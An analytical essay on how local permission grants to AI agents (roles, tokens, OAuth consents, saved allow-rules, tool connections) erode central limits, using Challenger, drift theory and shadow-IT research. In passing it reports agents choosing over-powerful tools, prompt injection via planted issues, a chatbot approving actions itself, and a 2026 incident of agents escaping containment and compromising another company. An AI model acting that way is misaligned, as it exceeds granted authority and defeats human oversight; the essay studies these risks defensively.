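# How local permission grants erode organizational limits on AI agents

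## How an AI agent gets its permissions, and who can widen them

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and credentials and chooses its own actions to complete a task. Organizations use agents to repair software, sort mail and maintain records. Many set central limits, which are rules or technical controls that apply to every team's agents. The teams and employees who use an agent can often widen its access themselves. This is a local grant, because it comes from the agent's users rather than the body that set the limit.

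A Microsoft security post from July 2026 presents the following as a common pattern, though it gives no count of how often it happens. A team sets up an agent with a broad "Reader" role, because the role is quick to assign and the work seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of designing a narrow role for the repairs, the team grants broader access than it intended and rarely revisits the decision. In Microsoft's cloud, the narrow role might allow writing to one storage account, while the quick choice might be a role over a whole subscription, the unit under which a company groups and pays for many such resources. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, since the team may well have the right to assign the broader role.

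### Permissions, grants and effective authority

The terms used here come from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, such as writing to one code repository. A grant is a decision that gives an agent one or more permissions, which the agent uses by presenting a credential, such as a key or a token. Some grants last for one action or one hour. Others create a standing permission, which stays in force between tasks until someone removes it. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. When people add permissions more readily than they remove them, access gradually grows beyond what is needed, which is usually called permission creep.

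What matters for safety is the agent's effective authority, which is everything it can cause to happen through all the credentials and tools within its reach. Parkinson and colleagues represent it as the set of operations the agent can bring about at a given moment, each paired with a resource. This authority can exceed the agent's permissions. For example, an agent with no permission to delete a database can still delete it if it can start a maintenance script that does so. A security team that adds up the grants it has issued may therefore underestimate the agent's authority, because tools can carry their own credentials and tool servers can keep old tokens.

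Security staff judge these arrangements by least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the privileges needed for the job. Organizations rarely achieved this even for people. Parkinson and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents make it harder, because the job changes from task to task and an agent may find partway through that it needs more permissions. A fixed set of permissions broad enough for all of an agent's tasks will often be too broad for the current one.

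### Two routes by which authority arrives

An AI agent can act on authority delegated by a user, or the organization can give it its own identity. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, supports both. In what Microsoft calls attended operation, the user signs in, and the platform exchanges the user's token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions. The agent can then reach only what the user has consented to and is authorized for. In unattended operation, no user takes part, and the agent's access depends on its own roles and the policies attached to its identity.

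A delegated agent has the permissions of whoever runs it, so the same assistant can do far more damage with a senior administrator's consent than with a trainee's. An agent with its own identity gains permissions as people add them to that identity, which they can do in several places. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) lists group memberships, directory roles, delegated permission grants and application permission grants for Entra, Microsoft's identity system. An administrator who checks only one of these sees only part of what the agent can do.

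All unpublished agents in a Foundry project share one identity, which spares developers from configuring permissions repeatedly. A role that one developer adds for one experiment therefore reaches every other unpublished agent in the project, and Microsoft tells customers to treat the shared identity as "a broader blast radius". Publishing an agent gives it a new identity without the old roles, so someone has to decide again what access it needs. This is one of the few times an agent's access shrinks by default.

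Many teams don't know which route their agent uses, or whether it uses more than one. According to Microsoft's July post, this becomes a problem after an incident, when the logs may show which tool ran but teams cannot tell from them who authorized the action or under what role.

### Where teams and employees can widen access

A role, as in the opening case, is probably the easiest local grant for a security team to find. Whoever administers a resource can normally assign one, and that person is often on the team that uses the agent. Assigning it takes a single command that specifies the agent, the role and the scope. The cloud platform records the assignment, and administrators can open a central inventory of all the company's agent identities. The record doesn't show whether the task required the role, so someone who knows the task has to judge that.

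Access tokens are easier to create and can be harder to track. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and any user can make one on GitHub, the site where many companies keep their code. When GitHub (2022) introduced "fine-grained" tokens, which a user can restrict to named repositories and particular permissions, it promised organizations approval policies for these tokens and full visibility into them. It also kept the older "classic" tokens, which cover every repository the user can access and need never expire. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, GitHub now deletes tokens that have gone unused for a year, but this rule doesn't affect a token that an agent uses regularly.

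The next grant point is an OAuth authorization. OAuth is a standard that gives an application limited access to a person's account at another service without revealing the password. The service shows the person which permissions the application is requesting and, if the person agrees, issues the application a token for those permissions. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) also lets an application obtain access on its own behalf, so OAuth can be used for both routes described above.

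Who may consent depends on the organization's settings, and the trend has been towards central control. Under Microsoft's older default, any employee could give an application access to their own mailbox. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a new default policy that restricts users' ability to give third-party applications access to files and sites, as Office 365 for IT Pros reported in *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* (2025). From late October 2025, Microsoft also required an administrator's consent for access to mail and Teams content (*Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*), and a further Microsoft notice in 2026 extended the requirement to permissions for contacts and tasks. These changes apply to organizations that follow Microsoft's managed policy; others keep their own settings. In either case, administrators can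 review the authorizations afterwards.

The remaining grant points are closer to the individual employee. Before many actions, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse that one action. The prompt often includes the option "yes, and don't ask again." According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, when a developer picks this option for a shell command, the program saves an allow-rule in a local settings file, and the rule applies to all future sessions in that repository. Developers can also write such rules by hand, and these may allow more than they appear to. For example, a rule that approves anything after "devbox run" also approves a command that deletes the working directory. Because the settings file is on the developer's machine, a security team will normally learn of the rule only if it collects those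 files.

Other products handle saved permissions differently. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined how users set and change permissions in five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, but under "Needs approval" it sometimes approved an action itself, in one case creating an email draft. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw a user's grant of access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it if the user went back to them. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and users could not grant it in advance. The sample is small, with five products from two companies, and the products change quickly, but it shows that a user's setting can differ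 from the permission actually in force.

A permission mode changes the approval prompts for a whole session. A Claude Code user can start the program with a flag that skips nearly all of them, which Anthropic recommends only in isolated environments. The milder "auto mode" has a second model review actions, and recent versions start interactive sessions in this mode unless a setting changes it. This default can reduce the number of actions a person approves without anyone in the company choosing it. Administrators can disable these modes through managed settings that developers cannot override. If they leave the modes on, they have to rely on whatever session records the company gathers to see which mode was used, while the developer sees the current mode in a status bar.

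Finally, an agent can gain permissions when someone connects it to a new tool. Agents commonly find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and programs called MCP servers offer those tools. A developer can add GitHub's MCP server to Claude Code with one command and a personal token, according to GitHub's instructions. An earlier version of those instructions told users to enable the permissions "that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools", which left the decision to the individual user. The server then works with that person's token. Any traffic GitHub logs appears as the activity of an employee who already had access, and the security team may have no sign that an agent is now behind it.

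### One token, forty tools

Parkinson and colleagues use this GitHub connection as their running example. A user asks a coding assistant to summarize the open issues of one repository, a task that needs two read-only tools on that repository. If the user has connected the assistant with a classic token carrying the "repo" scope, which covers private code, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, on any repository the user can access.

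The gap between what the token allows and what the task needs is larger than the number of tools suggests. In the paper's example, the user has 50 repositories. If each tool on each repository counts as one pair, the token allows about 2,000 pairs, including about 800 for writing, while the task needs only two. This count is rough because some tools do not act on a repository. The connection does not narrow this access to fit the request. GitHub (2026) explains that when the server receives a classic token, it reads the token's scopes at startup and hides the tools the token cannot use, so the tool list depends on the token, not the task.

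A fine-grained token with read access to the one repository would have been enough. But the user's next task, fixing a failing build, requires write access, and the one after that may concern a different repository. The user would have to return to the settings page for each new narrow token, so some people choose a broad one to save time. Others choose it because a fine-grained token, as GitHub acknowledges, cannot cover several organizations at once or contribute to a public repository where the user is not a member.

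Employees mostly leave their excess permissions unused, which is one reason such permissions have persisted in companies for so long. Agents do so less reliably, which makes their excess permissions a greater risk. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with lower privileges would have sufficed. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30 per cent of cases. An outsider can also try to steer an agent through text it reads, for example by planting a hostile instruction in a public issue. The resulting harm depends on what other permissions the agent has at that moment.

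### Three ways a central limit fails

An organization can remove a limit, for example by lifting its ban on classic tokens. It can also allow an exception for a stated case. For example, it might bar every agent from writing to the payroll system except the one that corrects bank details. A limit can also stay in force with its wording unchanged but no longer cover what the agents do.

The first two require a decision about the limit itself, so there is usually someone to ask about the decision and a way to reverse it, but the third happens without one. Political scientists have studied a similar process in legislation, which they call policy drift. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines drift as a substantial change in a policy's effects without a change in its formal rules, because circumstances have changed and nobody has updated the policy. The standard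 example is a minimum wage that does not rise with inflation, so the same law protects workers less each year. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) argues that scholars were slow to notice such changes because until recently they had generally treated institutions as fixed.

GitHub and Microsoft both document gaps that can weaken an organization's limits on agents. An organization on GitHub can require an owner's approval for personal access tokens, but GitHub's *Managing requests for personal access tokens in your organization* notes that the requirement covers only fine-grained tokens. Classic tokens work without approval unless the organization separately restricts them. Otherwise, an employee can connect an agent at once with a classic token, which is broader and less safe than a fine-grained one, and the agents with the widest access may never come under the approval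 rule. Microsoft states that when a company tightens its consent settings, the change affects only future authorizations, and applications keep the access that users gave them earlier until someone revokes it.

The comparison with legislation is imperfect, because Galvin and Hacker's cases come from American labor and social policy, where drift typically happens when lawmakers do nothing. In a company with agents, many people make small decisions to grant permissions alongside the central rule. Each grant looks more like what Galvin and Hacker call layering, in which a new policy added on top of an old one changes how the old one operates. Together, the grants can have the effect of drift, because the central rule restricts agents less even though its wording hasn't changed. The question is when local grants, each of them permitted and most of them reasonable, weaken a central limit this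 much, and which forms of governance keep them within bounds.

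## How organizations come to accept departures from their own rules

Many small permission grants can erode a central limit because the people who make them see nothing wrong with any single one. Accident researchers have tried to explain how this happens in organizations that take safety seriously. The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued with a new preface in 2016), she asked why NASA launched a space shuttle with a fault its engineers had known about for years. She attributed the launch to the normalization of deviance, a process by which a group comes to treat departures from its own standards as acceptable.

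### Four years of damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven astronauts died. A joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters had failed. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

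On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring in a booster joint by 0.053 inches. Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, suspected holes in the putty that shielded the ring and began testing the putty while the shuttle kept flying. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol argued that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. That margin of about 5 per cent became a reason to fly with damage. NASA accepted in its problem report that later flights might also show erosion, and concluded that this need not delay them.

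Vaughan's theory generalizes from this sequence. An anomaly appears, the responsible group analyses it and judges it acceptable, and the shuttle returns safely. At the next review, the group compares new damage with the damage it has already accepted rather than with the original expectation of none. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), a summary of her research for wildland firefighters, Vaughan calls the first acceptance the critical decision because later risk assessments used it as a precedent. Each later decision looked routine to the people making it, and they didn't notice that the decisions all went in the same direction.

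NASA held to that judgment even after a result contradicted the analysis behind it. On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. The backup ring held, but gas damaged it too. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, placed a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. He told the Presidential Commission that the constraint obliged him to check whether the latest damage lay within the program's "experience base", but each flight that survived new damage enlarged that base.

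One of NASA's safety checks made the erosion more common. Before launch, technicians pressurized the joints to test the rings for leaks, and the air blew holes in the putty. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. The engineers knew this, but accepted more erosion to get better proof that the rings were in place. By mid-1985, they interpreted damage on almost every flight as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

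Vaughan calls this a routine signal. She also describes mixed signals, where undamaged flights followed damaged ones and suggested that a fix had worked. Her third type, the weak signal, is one where the cause of some damage seemed unlikely to recur, as with cold weather. The worst damage up to then came in January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F after three freezing nights in Florida. The engineers didn't expect such a cold spell again, but Challenger launched with its joints at 31°F.

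### Rule-following and hindsight

The official view blamed managers for the Challenger accident. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall center, this view held that they knew or should have known the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. Press coverage went further, describing managers who broke safety rules to stay on schedule. Vaughan began with similar assumptions but changed her mind after studying the archives. The Thiokol engineers who objected on the eve of the launch had themselves recommended flying after earlier damage. Managers could also have delayed the launch until the afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F, if they had believed the morning was unsafe. She concluded that NASA had followed all its launch decision rules, and she described the apparent deviance as "conformity".

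This probably claims too much. The Presidential Commission found that Marshall had not reported the 1985 launch constraint to the next level of management, although NASA's problem-reporting rules required it. Vaughan may still be right about what the participants believed. Engineers took comfort from having completed every procedure and thought they had done all they could for safety. A team that assigns an agent a broad role can take the same comfort from being entitled to do so, even though the procedure doesn't establish that the agent needs the role.

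In *System Effects*, written after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan explains why senior officials did not correct the engineers' judgment. She argues that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but senior reviewers depended on the project engineers to tell them how serious it was, so four levels of review ratified one group's analysis. She calls this "structural secrecy" because it can occur without anyone hiding anything. Columbia had a similar history, with foam breaking off the fuel tank on flight after flight. It is a useful second case but not an independent one, because the organization was the same and Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated the accident.

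NASA stopped shuttle flights to repair faults that were a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. It was under the same schedule pressure then, so that pressure alone can't explain why it accepted the O-ring faults. NASA came to accept ambiguous faults, which the shuttle seemed to tolerate. An AI agent's excess permissions are usually faults of this ambiguous kind.

Critics of such histories object that hindsight makes drift look obvious. Anyone who knows how Challenger ended can pick the O-ring memos out of the paperwork for a vehicle with, by Vaughan's count, 60 million components. Vaughan responds by reconstructing the decisions in order, from documents of the time, to see what each warning meant to the people who received it. This largely answers the objection, although the documents also contain stronger warnings than her summary implies. Thiokol told NASA in February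 1985 that cold made leaks past the primary ring more likely, and in a bench test completed that June, a ring at 50°F had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes.

Vaughan studied the O-rings because a shuttle had exploded, and her method also cannot correct for that selection. If an organization accepts similar anomalies for decades without an accident, no commission investigates it and no public archive is created. Vaughan acknowledges part of the problem when she warns that, after Columbia, people focused on NASA's failures and overlooked the mistakes its reforms had prevented. Her cases can show how drift works, but not how often it ends in harm.

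### Drift without a precedent

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) explained drift through pressures to save money and effort, without requiring anyone to reinterpret warnings. He described the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Management pushes work away from economic failure, and employees look for ways to save effort. As people try small variations from day to day, both pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary. People may not see this boundary until they have crossed it.

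Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, in Belgium. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and harbor berths had each made economical decisions within their own departments. None of them could see how little safety margin the others had left. He argued that the same applies to any system with several layers of protection. Breaking one layer has no visible effect, so nobody learns from it, and the safety of one person's shortcut depends on which protections others have already given up.

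Rasmussen accepted that many departures from rules are improvements, and he built his theory around this point. He observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants who want to strike "work to rule". Nuclear plant operators who broke formal rules often had good reasons, given their workload and the time available. Employees have comparable reasons for working around security rules, and a developer who lets an agent run harmless tests without asking permission may have improved the work without reducing safety. The number of departures is therefore a poor measure of danger. Rasmussen recommended making the boundary of safe operation visible so that people could learn to work near it. He expected safety campaigns to help only while they continued, and he expected people to use up any extra margin that designers gave them.

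*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* put these ideas into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift Rasmussen described. This shows that his assumptions are enough to generate drift, but not that they hold in any particular company.

Scott Snook, an American lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organizational behavior, was interested in what happens between units. His *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994. All 26 people aboard died, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. The fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. The National Interest's *Tragedy* explains that the day's flight orders contained no details of the helicopter flight, so the controllers aboard a radar plane did not pass any on.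 According to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the operation's staff did not count the helicopter unit as part of the operation and had never set up a procedure for telling the air command about the unit's missions.

Snook called the mechanism "practical drift", which his publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adapts the general rules to its own work, and for a long time this does no harm because the units seldom depend on one another. When they eventually do, each acts as if the others still followed the written procedure.

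Leveson, Allen and Storey instead attribute the shootdown to inadequate control over safety at every level of the command. Both explanations can fit the same facts, but an investigator following Snook would look at the units and their habits, while one following Leveson and colleagues would look at the people above those units, who should have kept the rules in force or noticed that they had lapsed.

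### What each theory predicts about local grants

On all three accounts, an agent's access should widen over time, but they disagree about where and when.

In Vaughan's account, precedent matters most. If a security committee lets one agent write to a production database and six months pass without trouble, the committee will compare the next team's slightly broader request with that exception rather than with the original ban. If the account holds here, the size of each grant will depend on the size of the one before, and the written justifications will cite the absence of trouble. A near miss may even widen what the committee accepts, once someone has explained it. Careful review offers less protection than one would hope, since NASA's elaborate reviews did not stop it from accepting departures from its own rules.

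Rasmussen's theory can explain a departure from the rules even when no earlier departure set a precedent. An employee on the first day of a job may give an agent a broad access token because a narrow one takes longer to set up. If the theory is right, access should widen fastest where deadlines are tight and narrow permissions are inconvenient, and more slowly once narrow permissions become the easier option. The theory also implies that people's responses to a protection can offset part of its benefit. If a company confines its agents to an isolated test environment, for example, teams may respond by approving actions more freely.

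Snook's theory predicts harm even where no team's grants look excessive. One team might let its agent merge code without human review because the release team always inspects code before it goes live. The release team might let its own agent approve releases because a person has always reviewed the code by then. Each decision is sensible if the other team follows the written procedure, so an auditor who checks the teams one at a time could pass both, even though code can now go live without any human review.

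### From shuttles to AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted and discussed in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger argues that companies let the output of language models trigger consequential actions even though it is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence what the models read. When this goes well, as it usually does, companies relax or abandon human oversight because "it worked last time". In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

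Willison had a related worry about prompt injection, which is an attack through planted instructions. He asked whether anyone would care about it without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. Vaughan's work gives this pessimism some support, since she found that both NASA and the US Forest Service learned most about safety after people had died. However, Rehberger and Willison present an argument and do not measure how companies' oversight has changed.

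Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) made the longest case for the comparison in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, but they wrote about the laboratories that build AI, not the companies that use agents. They identify four conditions behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and find all four in AI laboratories: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. They also cite an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another company's systems. The incident shows that serious harm by agents is no longer hypothetical, although such an escape is a different problem from the attacks that worried Willison.

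People can also infer from past success that a local grant is safe, but the strength of that inference depends on the number of successes. If a system has run *n* times without failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost. That record was compatible with a failure rate of almost 12 per cent per flight, so it was weak evidence of safety. An agent can complete 3,000 tasks without failure in far less time, which lowers that highest rate to 0.1 per cent per task.

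But the formula assumes that the next run resembles the earlier ones. Challenger's launch did not, because it was 22 degrees colder than any before it. Similarly, an agent's record of ordinary tasks does not cover hostile instructions or newly connected tools, and the record becomes even less relevant when the model is updated. After 3,000 uneventful runs, a team has good reason to stop checking the same routine commands, but it has learned very little about how the agent would behave under attack.

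Production pressure also affects permission grants for AI agents. So does structural secrecy, because a security team depends on an agent's users to judge whether a grant was needed.

The comparison with NASA is weakest for the single employee who clicks "allow". NASA's engineers measured the damage, calculated a margin and defended it before several boards, while an employee who tells a coding agent not to ask again may spend a second on the decision, consult no standard and tell nobody. If the company never said which commands were acceptable, the employee may not be deviating from any rule. Rasmussen's idea that workers look for ways to reduce effort describes this behavior better, and usage records can show whether people let agents do more without asking as they gain experience. Vaughan's theory is a better fit for decisions that groups make and write down, such as a committee's fourth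 renewal of an exception.

The boosters returned from most flights with visible damage that engineers could measure in thousandths of an inch. A permission that an agent doesn't need leaves no comparable evidence, so teams have fewer warnings to explain away than NASA had, but also fewer chances to learn. They can, however, change course faster, because revoking a token takes minutes if someone knows which work depends on it, whereas redesigning a booster joint takes years.

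### What would count against the theory

The most serious complaint about normalization of deviance is that it can explain any accident after the fact. In Vaughan's account, NASA accepted damage when it was rare, when it came and went, and when it occurred on every flight. It is hard to think of a pattern of damage the theory could not explain. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found similar dynamics in every sector. This only partly answers the complaint, because researchers who set out to apply a concept tend to find it.

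Barkett and colleagues concede that full evidence exists only after a failure, and that signs of drift in AI laboratories are also consistent with learning. To distinguish the two, they propose looking at what prompts changes in safety policy. They expect a laboratory that is learning to change its policies when new safety information arrives, and one that is normalizing deviance to loosen them in response to what competitors do.

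A company could run a similar test on its agents' permissions, because it has dates for many of the grants. If the company is drifting, access would widen around deadlines and after quiet periods. If it is learning, access would widen after someone has tested the agent with the broader permission and shrink after near misses. Vaughan's account would be weakened if teams with long records without incidents received no broader grants than new teams doing the same work. Rasmussen's would be weakened if people kept choosing broad permissions after narrow ones had become just as easy, and Snook's if investigators kept finding that one team's grant was enough to cause the harm by itself. A simple count of permissions can't settle any of this, since it would rise whether the company was learning or drifting.

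## What studies of shadow IT and staff access rights found

Employees were widening their own access to software and data long before companies had AI agents. Researchers have interviewed them about it, studied a hospital's access logs and counted the permissions that people and programs leave unused. Nearly all of this work predates agents, so its figures describe workplaces without them. But it covers ordinary employees who go around a central limit to get their work done and cause no accident. The theories of drift, which rest largely on accident investigations, mostly leave these employees out.

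### Hidden and openly managed software

Shadow IT is technology that employees use for work without the approval or knowledge of the IT department. In *Shadow IT*, Haag and Eckhardt (2017) give the example of someone who quickly uploads a file to Dropbox instead of applying for an official remote connection. A spreadsheet macro that an employee writes without approval to save repetitive work also counts. Haag and Eckhardt report that 80 per cent of end users and 90 per cent of functional managers used shadow IT, and that its true extent was about ten times what chief information officers suspected. These figures come from trade articles of 2015 and 2016, so they are better evidence that shadow IT was common than of its exact extent.

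In *Business-Managed IT*, Kopper, Fuerstenau and colleagues (2018) gave that name to software that a business unit runs itself with the IT department's knowledge. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, used the distinction between the two categories to review 107 publications from January 2000 to August 2018. They treat shadow IT as hidden by definition, so a hidden system becomes business-managed IT when the IT department discovers it, even if the software doesn't change.

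Once the IT department discovers a shadow system, it can rate how critical the system is, and then shut it down, take it over, share responsibility for it or leave it with the business unit. For systems it doesn't know about, it has only general measures such as policies, training and monitoring. But the department may still do nothing about a system it can see. Haag and Eckhardt, who count some openly used software as shadow IT, describe IT managers who ignore it because they expect the drawbacks of enforcement to outweigh the benefits.

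Local grants to agents can also be open, like a cloud role, or hidden, like an employee's personal access token. Klotz and colleagues note that employees may disclose their own systems if the IT department offers to support them. The same could be true of agents, since a developer has little reason to report a token if the only likely response is an order to revoke it.

### Why employees do it, and what comes of it

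Klotz and colleagues counted how many of the 107 publications discussed each cause and effect of shadow IT and business-managed IT. The causes most often discussed, at 41 per cent each, were that official systems did not do what people needed and that IT departments and business units did not understand each other. Employees' own motivation and the example of their colleagues came next, at 30 per cent. Slow IT departments came up in 21 per cent, and a lack of restrictions in only 12 per cent.

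The effects they found were mixed:

| Benefit | Share of publications | Harm | Share of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | 33% | Security and privacy risks | 33% |
| More innovation | 25% | Poor integration, inconsistent data | 28% |
| Agility and flexibility | 16% | Duplication and inefficiency | 26% |
| User or customer satisfaction | 11% | Loss of control | 22% |
| Better collaboration | 9% | Dependence on a few employees | 15% |

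These shares measure what researchers wrote about and can't show whether companies gained more than they lost. Only 16 of the publications had a quantitative design, and 22 had no empirical part. Case studies and interviews were the most common methods. People can usually describe in an interview how a tool saved them time, but they may never find out that it exposed the company's data, so these methods probably make benefits easier to find than security losses.

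Some of the benefits were substantial. Employees at one company in the review had built a web platform that helped sales representatives and engineers with construction drawings, order schedules and calculations. Haag and Eckhardt add that managers often reject a new tool as too risky or unworkable, and that employees who secretly use it anyway may later prove the managers wrong. But Klotz and colleagues found only a few cases in which the expected economic benefits had materialized.

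The people who gain from such a system also tend to worry less about it. The review cites a study by Khalil and colleagues in which all ten IT managers mentioned security threats, compared with four of the ten business managers. Many employees don't know they are breaking a rule. In a study by Dittes and colleagues, 80 per cent of those who violated IT standards were unaware of it, and Silic and Back found that four of nine organizations had no policy covering shadow IT. Training should help in such cases, but Khalil and colleagues also found that greater awareness of the risks might not reduce the practice.

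Better official systems may not end shadow IT either. The review cites a study by Haag and colleagues in which people who used shadow systems and people who didn't found the mandatory system equally useful. People can have other reasons for using shadow systems. Haag and Eckhardt mention employees who use WhatsApp for team messages because their colleagues expect it.

Haag and Eckhardt expect that blocking an unofficial tool would create a vicious circle. Employees who turned to the tool because official systems got in their way would face a larger obstacle, so they would hide what they do and the IT department would learn even less. This is plausible, but Haag and Eckhardt presented it as a question for future research, not as a result. Klotz and colleagues consider a complete ban unreasonable in general, but they accept that one may make sense for critical processes or in highly regulated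 businesses.

### How much effort people will spend on security

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. They concluded that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves and for the organization, so employees who follow only some rules are not necessarily careless. Compliance was found to wane after a certain point. The researchers called the effort available before that point a compliance budget and argued that companies should manage it as carefully as a financial one.

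The effort of following security rules adds up across tasks, so whether people follow one rule depends partly on all the others they face. Suppose an employee will tolerate 20 minutes of security work a week and existing rules already take 18. A new rule that takes five minutes will probably fail, even if it is more important than the earlier ones. Its designers may then blame the employee's attitude, because five minutes seems a modest request. The slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* add that perceived effort matters more than measurable effort. A procedure that should take two minutes can feel much more burdensome when it interrupts difficult work.

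Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this mechanism, but not to establish where the limit lies or how much it differs between people. It is also unclear whether each person has a single budget, since people may run out of patience with one badly designed system and still comply elsewhere. The idea still matters for agents, because requesting a narrow token, renewing an expired credential and answering an approval prompt all take effort from developers who also have passwords to manage and training to complete. If a company wants developers to choose an agent's permissions carefully, it may have to remove some less important security task.

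### Teams that write their own security rules

*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), a much larger interview study, shows what people do when official security is too demanding. It analyzed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with employees of a large multinational company in the United States and Britain who worked in areas such as finance, customer service and network maintenance. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active measures to protect it, but many also broke the company's security policy.

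Usually they did so because of delays and obstacles. Security slowed down the work of 47 participants, and 53 said it had blocked a task. Slow IT support led 38 to find their own solutions. Of these, 13 described employees using other people's accounts because proper access took too long to arrive. One participant recalled a new team member who used his colleagues' logins until he received his own access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave. Another said the first trick he learned was to ask outside senders to change a file's extension so the company's filter would let it through.

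Kirlappos and colleagues call these arrangements shadow security. The term covers both the rule-breaking and the protections employees often added themselves. One participant moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted the copy, a precaution he knew was imperfect. Another 37 participants wrote down passwords they rarely used, but took some care to protect the paper. *Comply or die is dead*, a related analysis of 126 employees' reasons for not complying, also identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

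The study's findings about managers are the most relevant to local grants. Twenty-nine participants said that team managers decided who had access to data, and 57 said that they made sense of security through their manager or colleagues. But the three managers in the study had received no security training, and one said that the rules he gave his team were his own. The company had therefore delegated access decisions to people it had not prepared to make them. A team could move away from central policy with its manager's full approval, and its members might not notice. Teams could also end up with quite different rules that their own members thought sensible.

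The participants were volunteers from one firm who answered a company newsletter. The interviewers asked about policies without encouraging anyone to confess to infractions, so although 13 people brought up borrowed accounts, others may have used them without mentioning it. The company's security chief had encouraged people to take part and promised not to identify them, which probably made them more candid but may also have attracted employees who cared about security.

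Kirlappos and colleagues recommend using shadow security to improve official rules, since it shows where those rules don't fit the work. They also warn that it can give people a false sense of security, because employees protect the company only against risks they understand. This is a particular problem with AI agents, because most employees can see why a lost memory stick is dangerous, but fewer will think of prompt injection. A team that writes its own rules for an agent may therefore leave out the most important risk.

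### When the exception becomes the normal route

Hospitals have a good reason to let staff exceed their usual permissions. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems (2009)*, a doctoral thesis, explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules. In an emergency, a clinician's need for information takes precedence over the patient's privacy. Many hospital systems therefore give each role certain access and add an exception mechanism for opening records the role doesn't cover. Clinicians are supposed to use it rarely, and someone is supposed to check afterwards.

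Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, studied the access logs of a hospital's patient-record system. They found that staff used the exception mechanisms too often, and too widely across the hospital, for these uses to count as exceptions. The log was also too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff entered were uninformative. Neither the hospital's restrictive rule nor its audit trail did much to restrict access.

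Most of the exceptions may well have served patients, and the logs don't show that staff were prying. In that case, the fault lay in roles that didn't match how the hospital worked. But an auditor has little chance of finding a harmful exception among thousands of harmless ones, so an exception mechanism can stop protecting patients even if nearly everyone uses it honestly. This differs from NASA's acceptance of visible damage, because routine exceptions had made warnings at the hospital hard to see, and no one had to explain them away.

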